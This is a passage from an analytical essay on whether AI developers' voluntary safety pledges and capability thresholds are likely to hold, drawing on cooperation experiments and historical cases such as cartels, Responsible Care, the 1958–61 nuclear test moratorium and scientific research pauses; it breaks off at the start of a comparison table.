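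In some groups, the other two players learned whether the promiser had kept the earlier promise. When the promiser had kept it, players who knew this took an average of 11.84 tokens each per round, compared with 14.24 for players who did not know. Learning that the promiser had broken the promise made no significant difference to how much players took. Those who did not know about the broken promise already took more than 15 tokens, which left little room for an increase.

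A good record also changed how people responded to an uncooperative announcement. In the first round, the other players took about 0.4 more tokens for each extra token that a known promise-breaker planned to take, but only about 0.2 more when the player was a known promise-keeper.

The promisers' behaviour shows why early compliance is weak evidence of later compliance. Over the whole game, those who had broken the earlier promise exceeded their announcements by about 3 tokens on average and those who had kept it by 1.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant in the last two rounds, when the promise-breakers took about 4 tokens more than they had announced and the promise-keepers less than 2 more. A company that has kept a pledge when it had to give up little to do so may likewise behave differently near the end of the competition.

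This experiment shows what information about the pledger adds to cooperation. It cannot show how much cooperation would have fallen without pledges, because every group made them. Even with a known promise-keeper, the other players took more than half of what they could, and cooperation declined over the five rounds.

### From groups of players to AI developers

The results with bare numbers and simple pledges suggest that separate announcements, such as the safety policies that companies publish one by one, have a small effect and possibly none. The 25-token game is a better guide to agreements that executives reach in person and discuss again at regular meetings. In that game, one discussion closed about 43 percent of the gap between what silent groups achieved and the maximum, and repeated discussions closed about 66 percent.

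Several conditions in the laboratory were more favourable than those in the AI industry. Players learned the results after every round, whereas a secret training run may go unnoticed for months. Everyone who could use up the shared resource belonged to the group and could join its discussions, but some AI developers will stay outside any agreement. The players also started as equals. Jin and colleagues found no association between cooperation and whether players had symmetric positions, which is mildly reassuring, but people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

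Average cooperation can also mislead when a single defector can cause the harm. In the 25-token game, a group lost only part of its gain when one player cheated, but in an AI race like the one Fudenberg and Koh modelled, one racing firm can undo the others' restraint.

Suppose five developers make an agreement and each has an 87 percent chance of keeping it, the rate in the 25-token game with repeated discussion. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five keep it is 0.87⁵, or about 50 percent. It would be about 24 percent at the 75 percent rate that followed a single discussion, and about 82 percent at the 96 percent rate in groups that had voted for fines. Developers' decisions are unlikely to be independent, because each watches the others. If they tend to keep or break the agreement together, the chance that all five keep it is higher than these figures, but when the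 agreement fails, several companies are more likely to race at once.

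## Check whether the danger line can be located

In the shared-resource and public goods games, each token a player took or withheld did the group a little harm. Other dangers do little harm until a certain point, and then everyone suffers a large loss. If players know where that point is and how much each must contribute to avoid it, a player who withholds a share may cause that loss for everyone, including themselves. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a coordination problem like the assurance game, and promises can help because each player mainly needs to know that the others will do their part.

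*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of a catastrophe that begins at 2°C of warming and can be avoided only if large emitters such as China and the United States cut their emissions. A large emitter would then gain by cutting its own emissions if it was confident that enough others would cut theirs. Frontier AI is similar in that only a few companies can build the most capable models, so each company's choice matters a great deal. But this reasoning fails under *threshold uncertainty*, when nobody knows where the danger begins. Each player can then hope that a slightly smaller contribution will still be enough.

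### One player's choice

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with students in Magdeburg, Germany (*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, 2012). The students played once, in groups of ten. Each had €11, enough to buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the buyer. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

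Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw these figures and knew they were not binding. In one version, the group needed exactly 150 chips, or 15 each. In another, a computer picked the target after everyone had bought their chips, with every number between 100 and 200 equally likely.

Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and player A expects the other nine players to buy 135. A's fifteenth chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, so skipping it saves €0.95 but leaves the group one chip short, and A loses €15. Even skipping all fifteen would save only €5.25, so A does best by buying all fifteen. But if A expects the others to buy only 100, even twenty chips from A would leave the group short, so A does best by buying none. As in the assurance game, both full cooperation and no cooperation are stable.

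Now suppose the group needs between 100 and 200 chips. With 150, it has an even chance of escaping the loss. Skipping the fifteenth chip saves A €0.95 but raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which costs A €0.15 on average. Skipping all five expensive chips saves A €4.75 and adds €0.75 to its expected loss.

The group would still do better if A bought the expensive chips. Each one lowers the ten players' combined expected loss by €1.50 and pays them €0.50 in total, so the group gains €2 for every €1 A spends. Uncertainty has turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player finishes with €10 if all ten buy twenty chips, but €4 down if nobody buys any.

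How much uncertainty it takes depends on the size of the loss. If the critical number is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, one more chip within that range saves its buyer 15/*R* euros on average. An expensive chip is therefore worth its net cost of €0.95 only if *R* is no more than about 15.8. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, the chip would be worth buying for any *R* up to 100. By the same logic, a company whose executives think an AI disaster would destroy it has reason to hold back under much greater uncertainty than one that expects a temporary fall in profits.

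### How narrow the range must be

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) added three versions with narrower ranges to the original two. Each version had ten groups.

| Chips needed | Expected saving from one more chip | Average pledge | Average purchase | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
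|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it completes the total | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% | 4 for certain; the other 6 had a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | None; one group had a 7% chance |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, where the saving from a chip fell below €0.95. The range in the third row was only ten chips wider than in the second, but no group in the third row reached even the bottom of it.

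As uncertainty grew, players pledged slightly more but bought much less, so the pledges did not reveal the collapse. Players who pledged more also tended to buy more when the range was narrowest, but the size of a pledge was almost unrelated to what the player then bought in the two widest ranges. In a questionnaire after the game, players who faced little or no uncertainty mostly said their pledges signaled what they intended to do, while those who faced more uncertainty mostly said they were trying to get others to contribute. A company's ambitious pledge about a danger that nobody can locate may therefore be an attempt to influence rivals, and it is weak evidence of what the company will do.

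Barrett and Dannenberg had earlier found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation when groups knew where the threshold was. AI executives may therefore be able to cooperate even if they disagree about how bad a disaster would be, provided they all expect it to be bad enough and agree on where it begins.

### When players can watch one another

Players in the chip game could act only once. AI companies can see some of what their rivals do and respond to it, and they may learn more about the danger as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) studied these conditions with 240 people in Perth, Australia.

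Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 per round into a shared account. If the final total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Players made non-binding proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. In two versions, they unexpectedly learned halfway through that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed.

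| What players knew about the threshold | Average group total | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119.00 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | $101.40 | 42% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84–$156 | $109.40 | 38% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108–$132 | $124.20 | 61% |

Uncertainty again made disaster more likely, and the wider warning did not help. Groups given the narrower warning contributed significantly more than groups given none. Their chance of success rose from 42 to 61 percent, which was not a statistically significant increase, though Hurlstone and colleagues thought a larger experiment would probably have confirmed it.

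These results are more encouraging about cooperation than those of the chip game. For groups that faced the full range of $0 to $240, a total contribution of $106.67 would have maximised their combined expected earnings, yet it gives only a 44 percent chance of avoiding the loss. The groups came close to that total, whereas selfish players would have contributed about $11 in total, according to the model by Hurlstone and colleagues. So these groups often failed mainly because avoiding the loss reliably took a lot of money when the threshold could be almost anywhere, and less because members let one another down. But their contributions fell over the ten rounds, and they gave less than they had pledged.

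Groups that received the narrower warning made a different mistake. They could have guaranteed their safety by contributing $132, or $22 per member, but only two of the ten did. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of disaster. A company that knows roughly where a danger begins may likewise be tempted to set its limit at the best estimate, when safety requires the cautious end of the range.

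### When some players have more to give

AI companies differ in wealth, computing power and how far ahead they are, so they may disagree about who should give up most. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues studied this problem with a known target in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011). Groups of six had to collect €120 over ten rounds, and if they failed, there was a 50 percent chance that everyone would lose their remaining money.

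The computer made the decisions in the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it took €2 per round from every player. In the unequal groups, it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three, so three players entered the fourth round with €28 and three with €40. In half of the groups, players could announce how much they planned to contribute after the third round and again after the seventh.

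| Groups | Reached the target without pledges | Reached the target with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Pledges appeared to help most when players were unequal, although with so few groups even the rise from two to six is only suggestive. Players largely kept their pledges, even though cooperation paid only modestly. The unequal groups pledged an average of €32.60 per group for the last three rounds and contributed €31.80. In the equal groups, each player would finish with €20 if everyone contributed €2 per round, and could expect €17 if nobody contributed after the third round.

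The richer players' early contributions were important. In unequal groups that succeeded, rich players contributed an average of €3.17 in the fourth round, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Over the whole game, rich and poor members of successful groups gave about the same amount, whereas in failing groups the poor gave €18.17 each and the rich €12.83. The players also disagreed about what was fair, with 90 percent of the poor but only 62 percent of the rich thinking that the rich should contribute more in the later rounds. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a similar experiment in which poorer players sometimes contributed twice as much as richer ones.

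If AI companies behave similarly, a pledge among them is more likely to hold when the leader makes a visible sacrifice early. A leader that asks its rivals to slow down while keeping its full advantage is like a rich player who contributes little in the fourth round. But this finding comes from games with a known target, where the poorer players could see exactly how much the group still needed and therefore whether the richer players were offering enough.

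### The zone of ambiguity

A threshold pledge depends on whether someone can tell when a model has reached the threshold. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that this had proved much harder than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biological weapons as an example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high.

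The threshold is hard to locate partly because of how it is worded. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic defined the lower biological and chemical threshold as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain biological or chemical weapons and use them. A quiz can measure what a model knows about biology, but to measure how much it helps, people must attempt laboratory work with and without it. Somebody must then decide how large a difference is significant.

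Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this kind, in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But the models dated from the middle of 2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out in February 2026. Anthropic had the same problem with a laboratory trial it supported, and the results of that trial were ambiguous.

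Experts also disagree about what a trial of novices can show. Some find it reassuring that laboratory work requires practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argued against relying on this, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, a model could become dangerous well before it can turn a novice into a competent laboratory scientist. So experts disagree about where the danger begins, as well as whether a particular model has reached that point.

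The ambiguity increased later in 2026. In June, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. Anthropic defines the threshold in terms of significant help to such groups, so its conclusion must have depended on how much help it thought the model gave, or with which weapons. In September, MCNAIR published an outside review of the same judgment for Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that the judgment relied on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

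OpenAI also has to rely on indirect measures. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI used for its GPT-6.2 models in November. One tests how well a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another tests whether it can invent methods in computational biology, because scientific creativity might lead to threats that are "hard to anticipate". A high score on either shows that a model is good at research, but not whether it has crossed a line defined by weapons. Turner's preprint *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* examines how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

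Outside testers have little time to resolve these questions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's independent assessment of OpenAI's most capable GPT-6.2 model. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. Its findings on the model's abilities were mixed, with some results changed since earlier models but no distinct jump. Its findings on safeguards were much clearer. An early version, tested with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. In under three weeks, SecureBio established whether a safeguard worked but did not settle how dangerous the model would be without it.

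### What companies do when they cannot tell

In the best-known cases, companies responded to this uncertainty by doing more, though the chip game might suggest they would use it as an excuse to do less. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards in May 2025 without being sure that its model needed them. In July 2025, OpenAI likewise decided to "treat" a new product as having high biological and chemical capability and activated the matching safeguards, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card*.

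But Anthropic later described the cost of its safeguards as reasonable and warned that it might not be at higher thresholds. In the chip game, too, many players who faced great uncertainty still bought their ten cheap chips but stopped buying the expensive ones. If companies behave the same way, they will add affordable filters when a threshold is unclear but resist a long pause. The two early cases involved affordable safeguards, so they cannot show whether companies would accept a costly one.

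One company's caution also does little to persuade the others. Anthropic found that its ambiguous test results made only a weak case for wider action. Panjabi (2026) argued in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis, in addition to voluntary safeguards. Testing in 2026 did not provide such a trigger for biological weapons.

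### A line drawn by a company

The threshold in these experiments was built into the game, and groups that missed it automatically lost money. A capability threshold is a line that a company draws, and crossing it causes no damage by itself. Whether a model falls slightly above or below that line therefore doesn't show whether it is dangerous.

The most hopeful result, that talk worked in the chip game when the threshold was known, does not carry over directly to AI developers. Talk worked because missing the threshold cost every player €15, and a company that crosses its own threshold suffers no such loss. Even a perfectly clear capability threshold would turn a race between developers into a coordination problem only if they believed that real danger begins near it, or expected to lose staff, customers or their rivals' restraint by crossing it.

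Another difference is that a player in the experiments could make up for another's shortfall by giving more, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model a careful firm cannot make up for a rival that races ahead. The players also knew the range of possible thresholds and the odds, whereas developers have private test results and may disagree about both. So we cannot use the figure of 15.8 chips, or any percentage derived from it, to work out how precise an AI evaluation needs to be.

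The warning about uncertainty does apply to AI companies, partly for a different reason. If companies cannot tell where the danger begins, each can hope that going a little further will be safe. And if a company's own line is vague, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has been honest about crossing it. For example, Anthropic reported meeting the automated-research threshold almost four months after the date by which METR thought it had plausibly done so. A rival that had promised to respond when Anthropic reached the threshold could have defended using either date. That gap alone is more than half of the six-month lag that restraint survived in the first detection-lag example.

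Unlike the players in the experiments, developers can choose where to put the threshold. A developer can tie it to something outsiders can measure, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model or the model's score on a named test. A clear line may still be in the wrong place, because a model trained with less computing power can be more dangerous than one trained with more. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, but that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for less demanding safeguards. An experiment by Milinski and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe, gives this idea some support. Groups that also had to reach an intermediate target halfway through the game were modestly more likely to reach the final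 one, although the players knew exactly where the final threshold was.

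## Compare with promises kept and broken by firms, states and scientists

In nearly all of these experiments, each player decided alone. A company decides through executives, directors and investors, who talk things over and can overrule or replace the person who gave a promise. Experiments suggest that deciding as a group makes cooperation harder. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues pooled 130 comparisons of how individuals treat other individuals and how groups treat other groups, in situations such as the prisoner's dilemma that give both sides reasons to cooperate and to compete. Groups were generally more competitive. The researchers attribute this to fear and greed, with groups more afraid of being exploited and keener to exploit the other side.

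### Promises made by teams

In *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver* (2019), Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues ran Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game at Ohio State University with individuals and with teams of two. Teammates chatted by computer, agreed on a message to the other side, and then decided together whether to roll the die or take the money. Each teammate received the full payoff, so each had as much to gain from breaking a promise as an individual player did.

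Individuals promised to roll in 57 percent of cases and teams in 56 percent, but individuals kept 60 percent of their promises and teams only 27 percent. Relying on an individual's promise earned the other side $6.00 on average, more than the $5 from opting out, while relying on a team's promise earned $2.70. Messages raised the overall rate of rolling from 26 to 45 percent among individuals, which gives the original Santa Barbara result some support after the failed replication. Among teams, the rate rose from 21 to 26 percent, a rise that could be due to chance.

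In the chat logs, teammates reassured each other. One student asked whether not rolling made them a bad person, and the other replied, "yeah but me too so whatever… worth the guilt." Coders who read the chats found no team that chose to roll in order to be consistent with its message. Nearly half of the teams had decided what to do before sending their first message. Of those that had already decided not to roll, 36 percent promised to roll anyway.

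Nielsen and colleagues also tested whether team members cared more about their teammate's earnings than about a stranger's. They let one member decide alone for both, while the other could neither speak nor see the choice. These deciders rolled 61 percent of the time, or 65 percent if the two had first played a word game together. Both rates were higher than for individuals playing only for themselves. Nielsen and colleagues suggested that the deciders did not want to look selfish to a teammate who could guess their choice from the payment. Only 30 people made the decisions in these versions, but the results suggest that private discussion, rather than loyalty to a teammate, weakened the promises.

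A leadership team that meets in private and holds the same stock options somewhat resembles the chatting pairs. A chief executive who must explain a decision to employees is a little more like the lone decider. Companies also contain people who will object when their colleagues want to break a promise, which two students who have just met may not do. Still, the figures for individuals seem too high for organisations. In the earlier example of the legislator, the rise found among teams would increase the company's chance of maintaining its safeguards from 45 percent to only 50 percent.

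### How long cartels last

A cartel is an agreement among competitors to hold back, usually by selling less or charging more, and each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others. Courts will not enforce such agreements and many governments now prosecute them, but before the Second World War firms in many countries could sign them openly. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reports that members of the early international cartels generally assumed their contracts were legal but unenforceable. They could talk freely, ask one another for information and impose penalties, but could not ask an outsider to enforce the agreement. AI developers that sign a pledge are in a similar position, except that competition law now limits what rivals may arrange among themselves.

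In the simplest model of a cartel, *n* equal firms share the profit that a monopolist would earn. A cheater takes all of it for one period, after which competition brings everyone's profit to zero. Under the detection-lag formula, the cartel holds only if *d*, the weight a firm puts on the next period, is at least 1 − 1/*n*. That minimum is 0.5 with two firms, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. It rises because each extra member reduces a loyal firm's share of the profit, while a cheater still takes all of it.

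The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price-cutting would undermine cartels. Levenstein and Suslow surveyed dozens of studies to see whether it had. In the large samples, cartels lasted 3.7 to 10 years on average, with a median of about five or six years in a wide range of studies. But these averages combine short-lived and long-lived cartels. Among 42 international cartels that authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, a large number lasted only a year, about twice as many lasted between four and six years, and a few lasted much longer. In one of the short ones, producers of the pesticide aluminium phosphide tried to fix prices from January to November 1990, and gave up because a major producer would not take part. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

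In a study of American export cartels, cartels in their tenth year were 28 to 48 percent more likely to dissolve than those in their fifth. Levenstein and Suslow explained that outsiders have had more time to enter the market. However, industries that try again after a cartel fails tend to form longer-lasting ones, because firms learn how to run them.

Cheating caused fewer of the breakdowns than Stigler's argument suggests. Levenstein and Suslow examined detailed histories of 50 cartels in 19 industries. New competitors ended just over a third of these cartels, and disputes over how to share the gains ended about a quarter. War ended 15 percent, and legal action a little over 10 percent. Cheating ended only three of the 50. The figures from larger samples are less clear because they combine cheating with open disagreement. Together, the two ended between 24 and 59 percent of the cartels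 in those samples. Historians also prefer to write about successful cartels, which may make cheating look rarer than it was.

Members of successful cartels worked hard to make cheating visible. Some sold everything through a joint agency, while others regularly reported their sales to one another or to a third party. In the bromine industry, a firm that broke the agreement usually negotiated a payment to the others, so they had no need to start a price war. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may have destroyed some of them, or members of failing cartels may simply have had more to retaliate against, but in either case a grim trigger works best when the threat alone deters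 cheating.

The bromine cartel also shows that a firm may break an agreement once that threat disappears. War prevented the German producers from exporting, so they could no longer punish their American partner, Dow Chemical, for breaking the agreement. Dow soon began selling bromides in the regions the agreement reserved for the Germans. If an AI developer falls too far behind to threaten the leader, the leader may likewise break its promise.

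The cartel record is discouraging for AI pledges in two ways. Cartel members profit from restraint at once through higher prices, whereas a developer that slows down loses revenue in return for a lower chance of disaster. New competitors were also the most common cause of cartel breakup in the case studies, so an agreement among today's leading developers may fail even if all of them keep it.

A typical cartel lasts five or six years, which is a long time in AI, so a promise of restraint that lasted as long might be enough for some purposes. But how long an agreement lasts is a poor measure of its effect. A British government survey found that the members of some cartels had carried out their agreements only in part or not at all. A company can likewise leave a pledge on its website for years without fully keeping it.

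### The Sugar Institute

The best-documented example of rivals dealing with suspected cheating is the Sugar Institute, a trade association formed by American cane-sugar refiners at the end of 1927. Its members agreed to announce their prices publicly, give no secret discounts and follow standard business practices, which made hidden price cuts easier to spot. They did not fix prices directly. The economists David Genesove and Wallace Mullin used surviving notes from the members' weekly meetings in a 2001 study.

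According to Levenstein and Suslow, Genesove and Mullin found that the Institute served as a kind of court, where a refiner accused of cheating could try to prove its innocence with facts or logical argument. Some refiners had cheated, but outside the South the others ignored the violation or matched it rather than abandon the agreement. The arrangement lasted until the Supreme Court ruled against many of the Institute's practices in 1936.

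The refiners could respond more mildly than the grim trigger prescribes because each violation was small and they could usually establish what had happened before anyone overreacted. A developer that hears a rumour of a rival's secret training run would benefit from a similar forum for raising its suspicion. But that suspicion would be harder to confirm, because a training run need not have any witnesses outside the company, while customers know about the secret discounts they receive and talk about them. A secret training run could also give the rival a lasting lead, which other developers might not be able to undo by matching the breach months later.

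### Responsible Care

Responsible Care resembles AI safety policies more closely than a cartel does, because it called for companies to spend money on reducing harm to other people. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and public confidence in the whole industry had fallen. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing waste and pollution but didn't specify by how much. Firms assessed their own progress and sent in a report signed by the chief executive.

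King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using a federal database to which American factories must report their toxic emissions. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and the rest formed the comparison group. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

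Larger and better-known firms were more likely to be members, as were firms that polluted more than others in their branch. Neither of two statistical models gave any sign that membership helped. In one, members improved more slowly than non-members after joining, and in the other, which allowed for fixed differences between firms, membership had no significant effect. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have reported great progress. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry sped up.

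King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. The association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its directors called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could impose on one another. Firms could therefore join for the sake of their reputation and leave the expensive work to others. Membership also made good and bad firms harder to tell apart, which eased the pressure on the bad ones.

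Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that firms might have joined the programme because they found pollution unusually hard to cut and wanted help. If so, their slow progress would be weak evidence of the programme's effect. The model that allowed for fixed differences avoided this problem but relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

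Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for plants that entered the programme for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. For example, a firm might join because of pressure from regulators in New Jersey, and its plant in Louisiana would then become a member too. In the published version of their study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they applied this method to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so membership set a plant back by roughly four years.

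The programme did better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A different statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large. One possible reason the programme did better on accidents is that an explosion damages the firm's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the plant's neighbours. If so, companies are more likely to keep safety promises about harms they would suffer themselves. An AI company might reliably protect its model weights from thieves but do less about risks that fall mainly on the public.

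Members had previously assessed their own compliance, but from 2005 they had to let outside certifiers check it. This made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no discernible average effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. The certifiers examined how firms managed their plants but did not set limits on emissions. Similarly, an outside auditor can confirm that an AI company followed its own policy without showing that the policy makes its models safe.

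King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear plant operators set up to regulate themselves. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation had already reduced the competition between them. It could also turn to the government. Twice it gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered the plant to shut down. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute's most successful promises were therefore, strictly speaking, enforceable.

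### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The nuclear powers faced a temptation closer to that of AI developers, because every test could improve a weapon and no authority could forbid one. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, while the United States was about to begin one. The Americans and the British went ahead with their tests. That August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for one year from 31 October, when treaty talks would open in Geneva, as long as the Soviet Union did not test either. Britain made a similar offer.

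The moratorium almost failed in its first week. The Soviet government had resumed testing in September, arguing that the other two had never stopped, and it carried out two more tests on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said that these tests released the United States from its offer but that it would hold back for the time being. None of the three countries then tested a nuclear weapon for almost three years. If Eisenhower had treated the first breach as final, as a grim trigger requires, the moratorium would have ended almost immediately.

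Each side could detect large explosions in the atmosphere because they spread radioactive debris and sent out pressure waves that distant instruments could pick up. Small underground tests were harder to detect. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs agreed that a network of about 170 ground stations, with some on-site inspections, could police a ban down to about five kilotons. New American data soon suggested that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow, and nobody built the network.

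They had not agreed on exactly what counted as a test either. During the moratorium, the American laboratory at Los Alamos secretly carried out experiments in which small amounts of nuclear material underwent fission, each releasing less energy than a pound of TNT. The US government did not regard these as weapons tests, but a Soviet official might have.

The promises also weakened over time. The United States extended its suspension to the end of 1959. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that the country would consider itself free to resume testing after the suspension expired, but would give notice first. From January 1960, the Americans therefore refrained from testing though they had promised only to give notice. The Soviet government had said that it would not test again unless the Western powers did. France had promised nothing, and exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

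In July 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a meeting of weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume that autumn. The Soviet government announced the decision publicly on 30 August, citing the tension over Berlin and the French tests. The first explosion followed two days later, and the Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest in history. The United States responded with an underground test on 15 September, but took until the following April to start a new series in the atmosphere.

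Negotiators in Geneva had spent years on the danger of secret tests, but the Soviet Union prepared in secret and then resumed testing openly. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection, and that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on experiments that might never take place. A company that pauses in good faith and lets its engineers move on to other work would be at the same disadvantage against a rival that had kept its training run ready to start. Such a company might benefit more from a rival's promise of two months' notice than from a promise to pause that the rival can end overnight.

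Changes of leadership mattered less here than the experiments on teams might suggest. Kennedy continued Eisenhower's restraint when he took office in January 1961, while Khrushchev broke a promise that his own government had made. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which they could not reliably detect from a distance.

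### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They made a non-binding request that colleagues throughout the world put off two kinds of experiment until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have put genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria.

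The pause lasted about seven months, and no scientist is known to have broken it. In February 1975 some 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, but that the most dangerous ones should stay on hold. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these principles into rules for the scientists it funded.

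Several conditions made this restraint easier than a pause in AI would be. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and Berg and other leading users of it had signed the letter. Berg had already put off such an experiment in 1971 after colleagues raised concerns, so those asking for the pause were also giving up some of their own work. A scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results, and scientists get little credit for unpublished discoveries. An AI company, by contrast, can sell a model without explaining how it was made.

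The stakes rose quickly once there was money to be made. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the gene for insulin used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. They had broken the later rules, not the 1974 pause, but the episode suggests that the original request might have met more resistance if it had been made in 1977.

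The second pause concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared an accident or deliberate misuse of the results. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced they would stop such work for 60 days.

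The 60 days passed without agreement on how to do the research safely, and the signatories extended the pause without setting a new end date. They ended it on 23 January 2013, saying it had served its purpose by giving health authorities time to review the benefits and safeguards. Scientists were to resume only in countries that had decided the conditions for the work. Those with US funding therefore had to wait for the US government to publish its rules, which it did that February.

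The people who made this promise also decided when they had fulfilled it. To their credit, they kept it for six times as long as they had first said they would. But they gave up less than it might seem, because both groups had finished their main experiments before the pause began and published them during it. The US government stopped funding a wider range of such experiments from October 2014 until December 2017. That pause did not require scientists' agreement, and it lasted three times as long as the voluntary one.

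### The cases side by side

| Case | Parties | Could others see a breach? | Gain from cheating | End date | Outcome |
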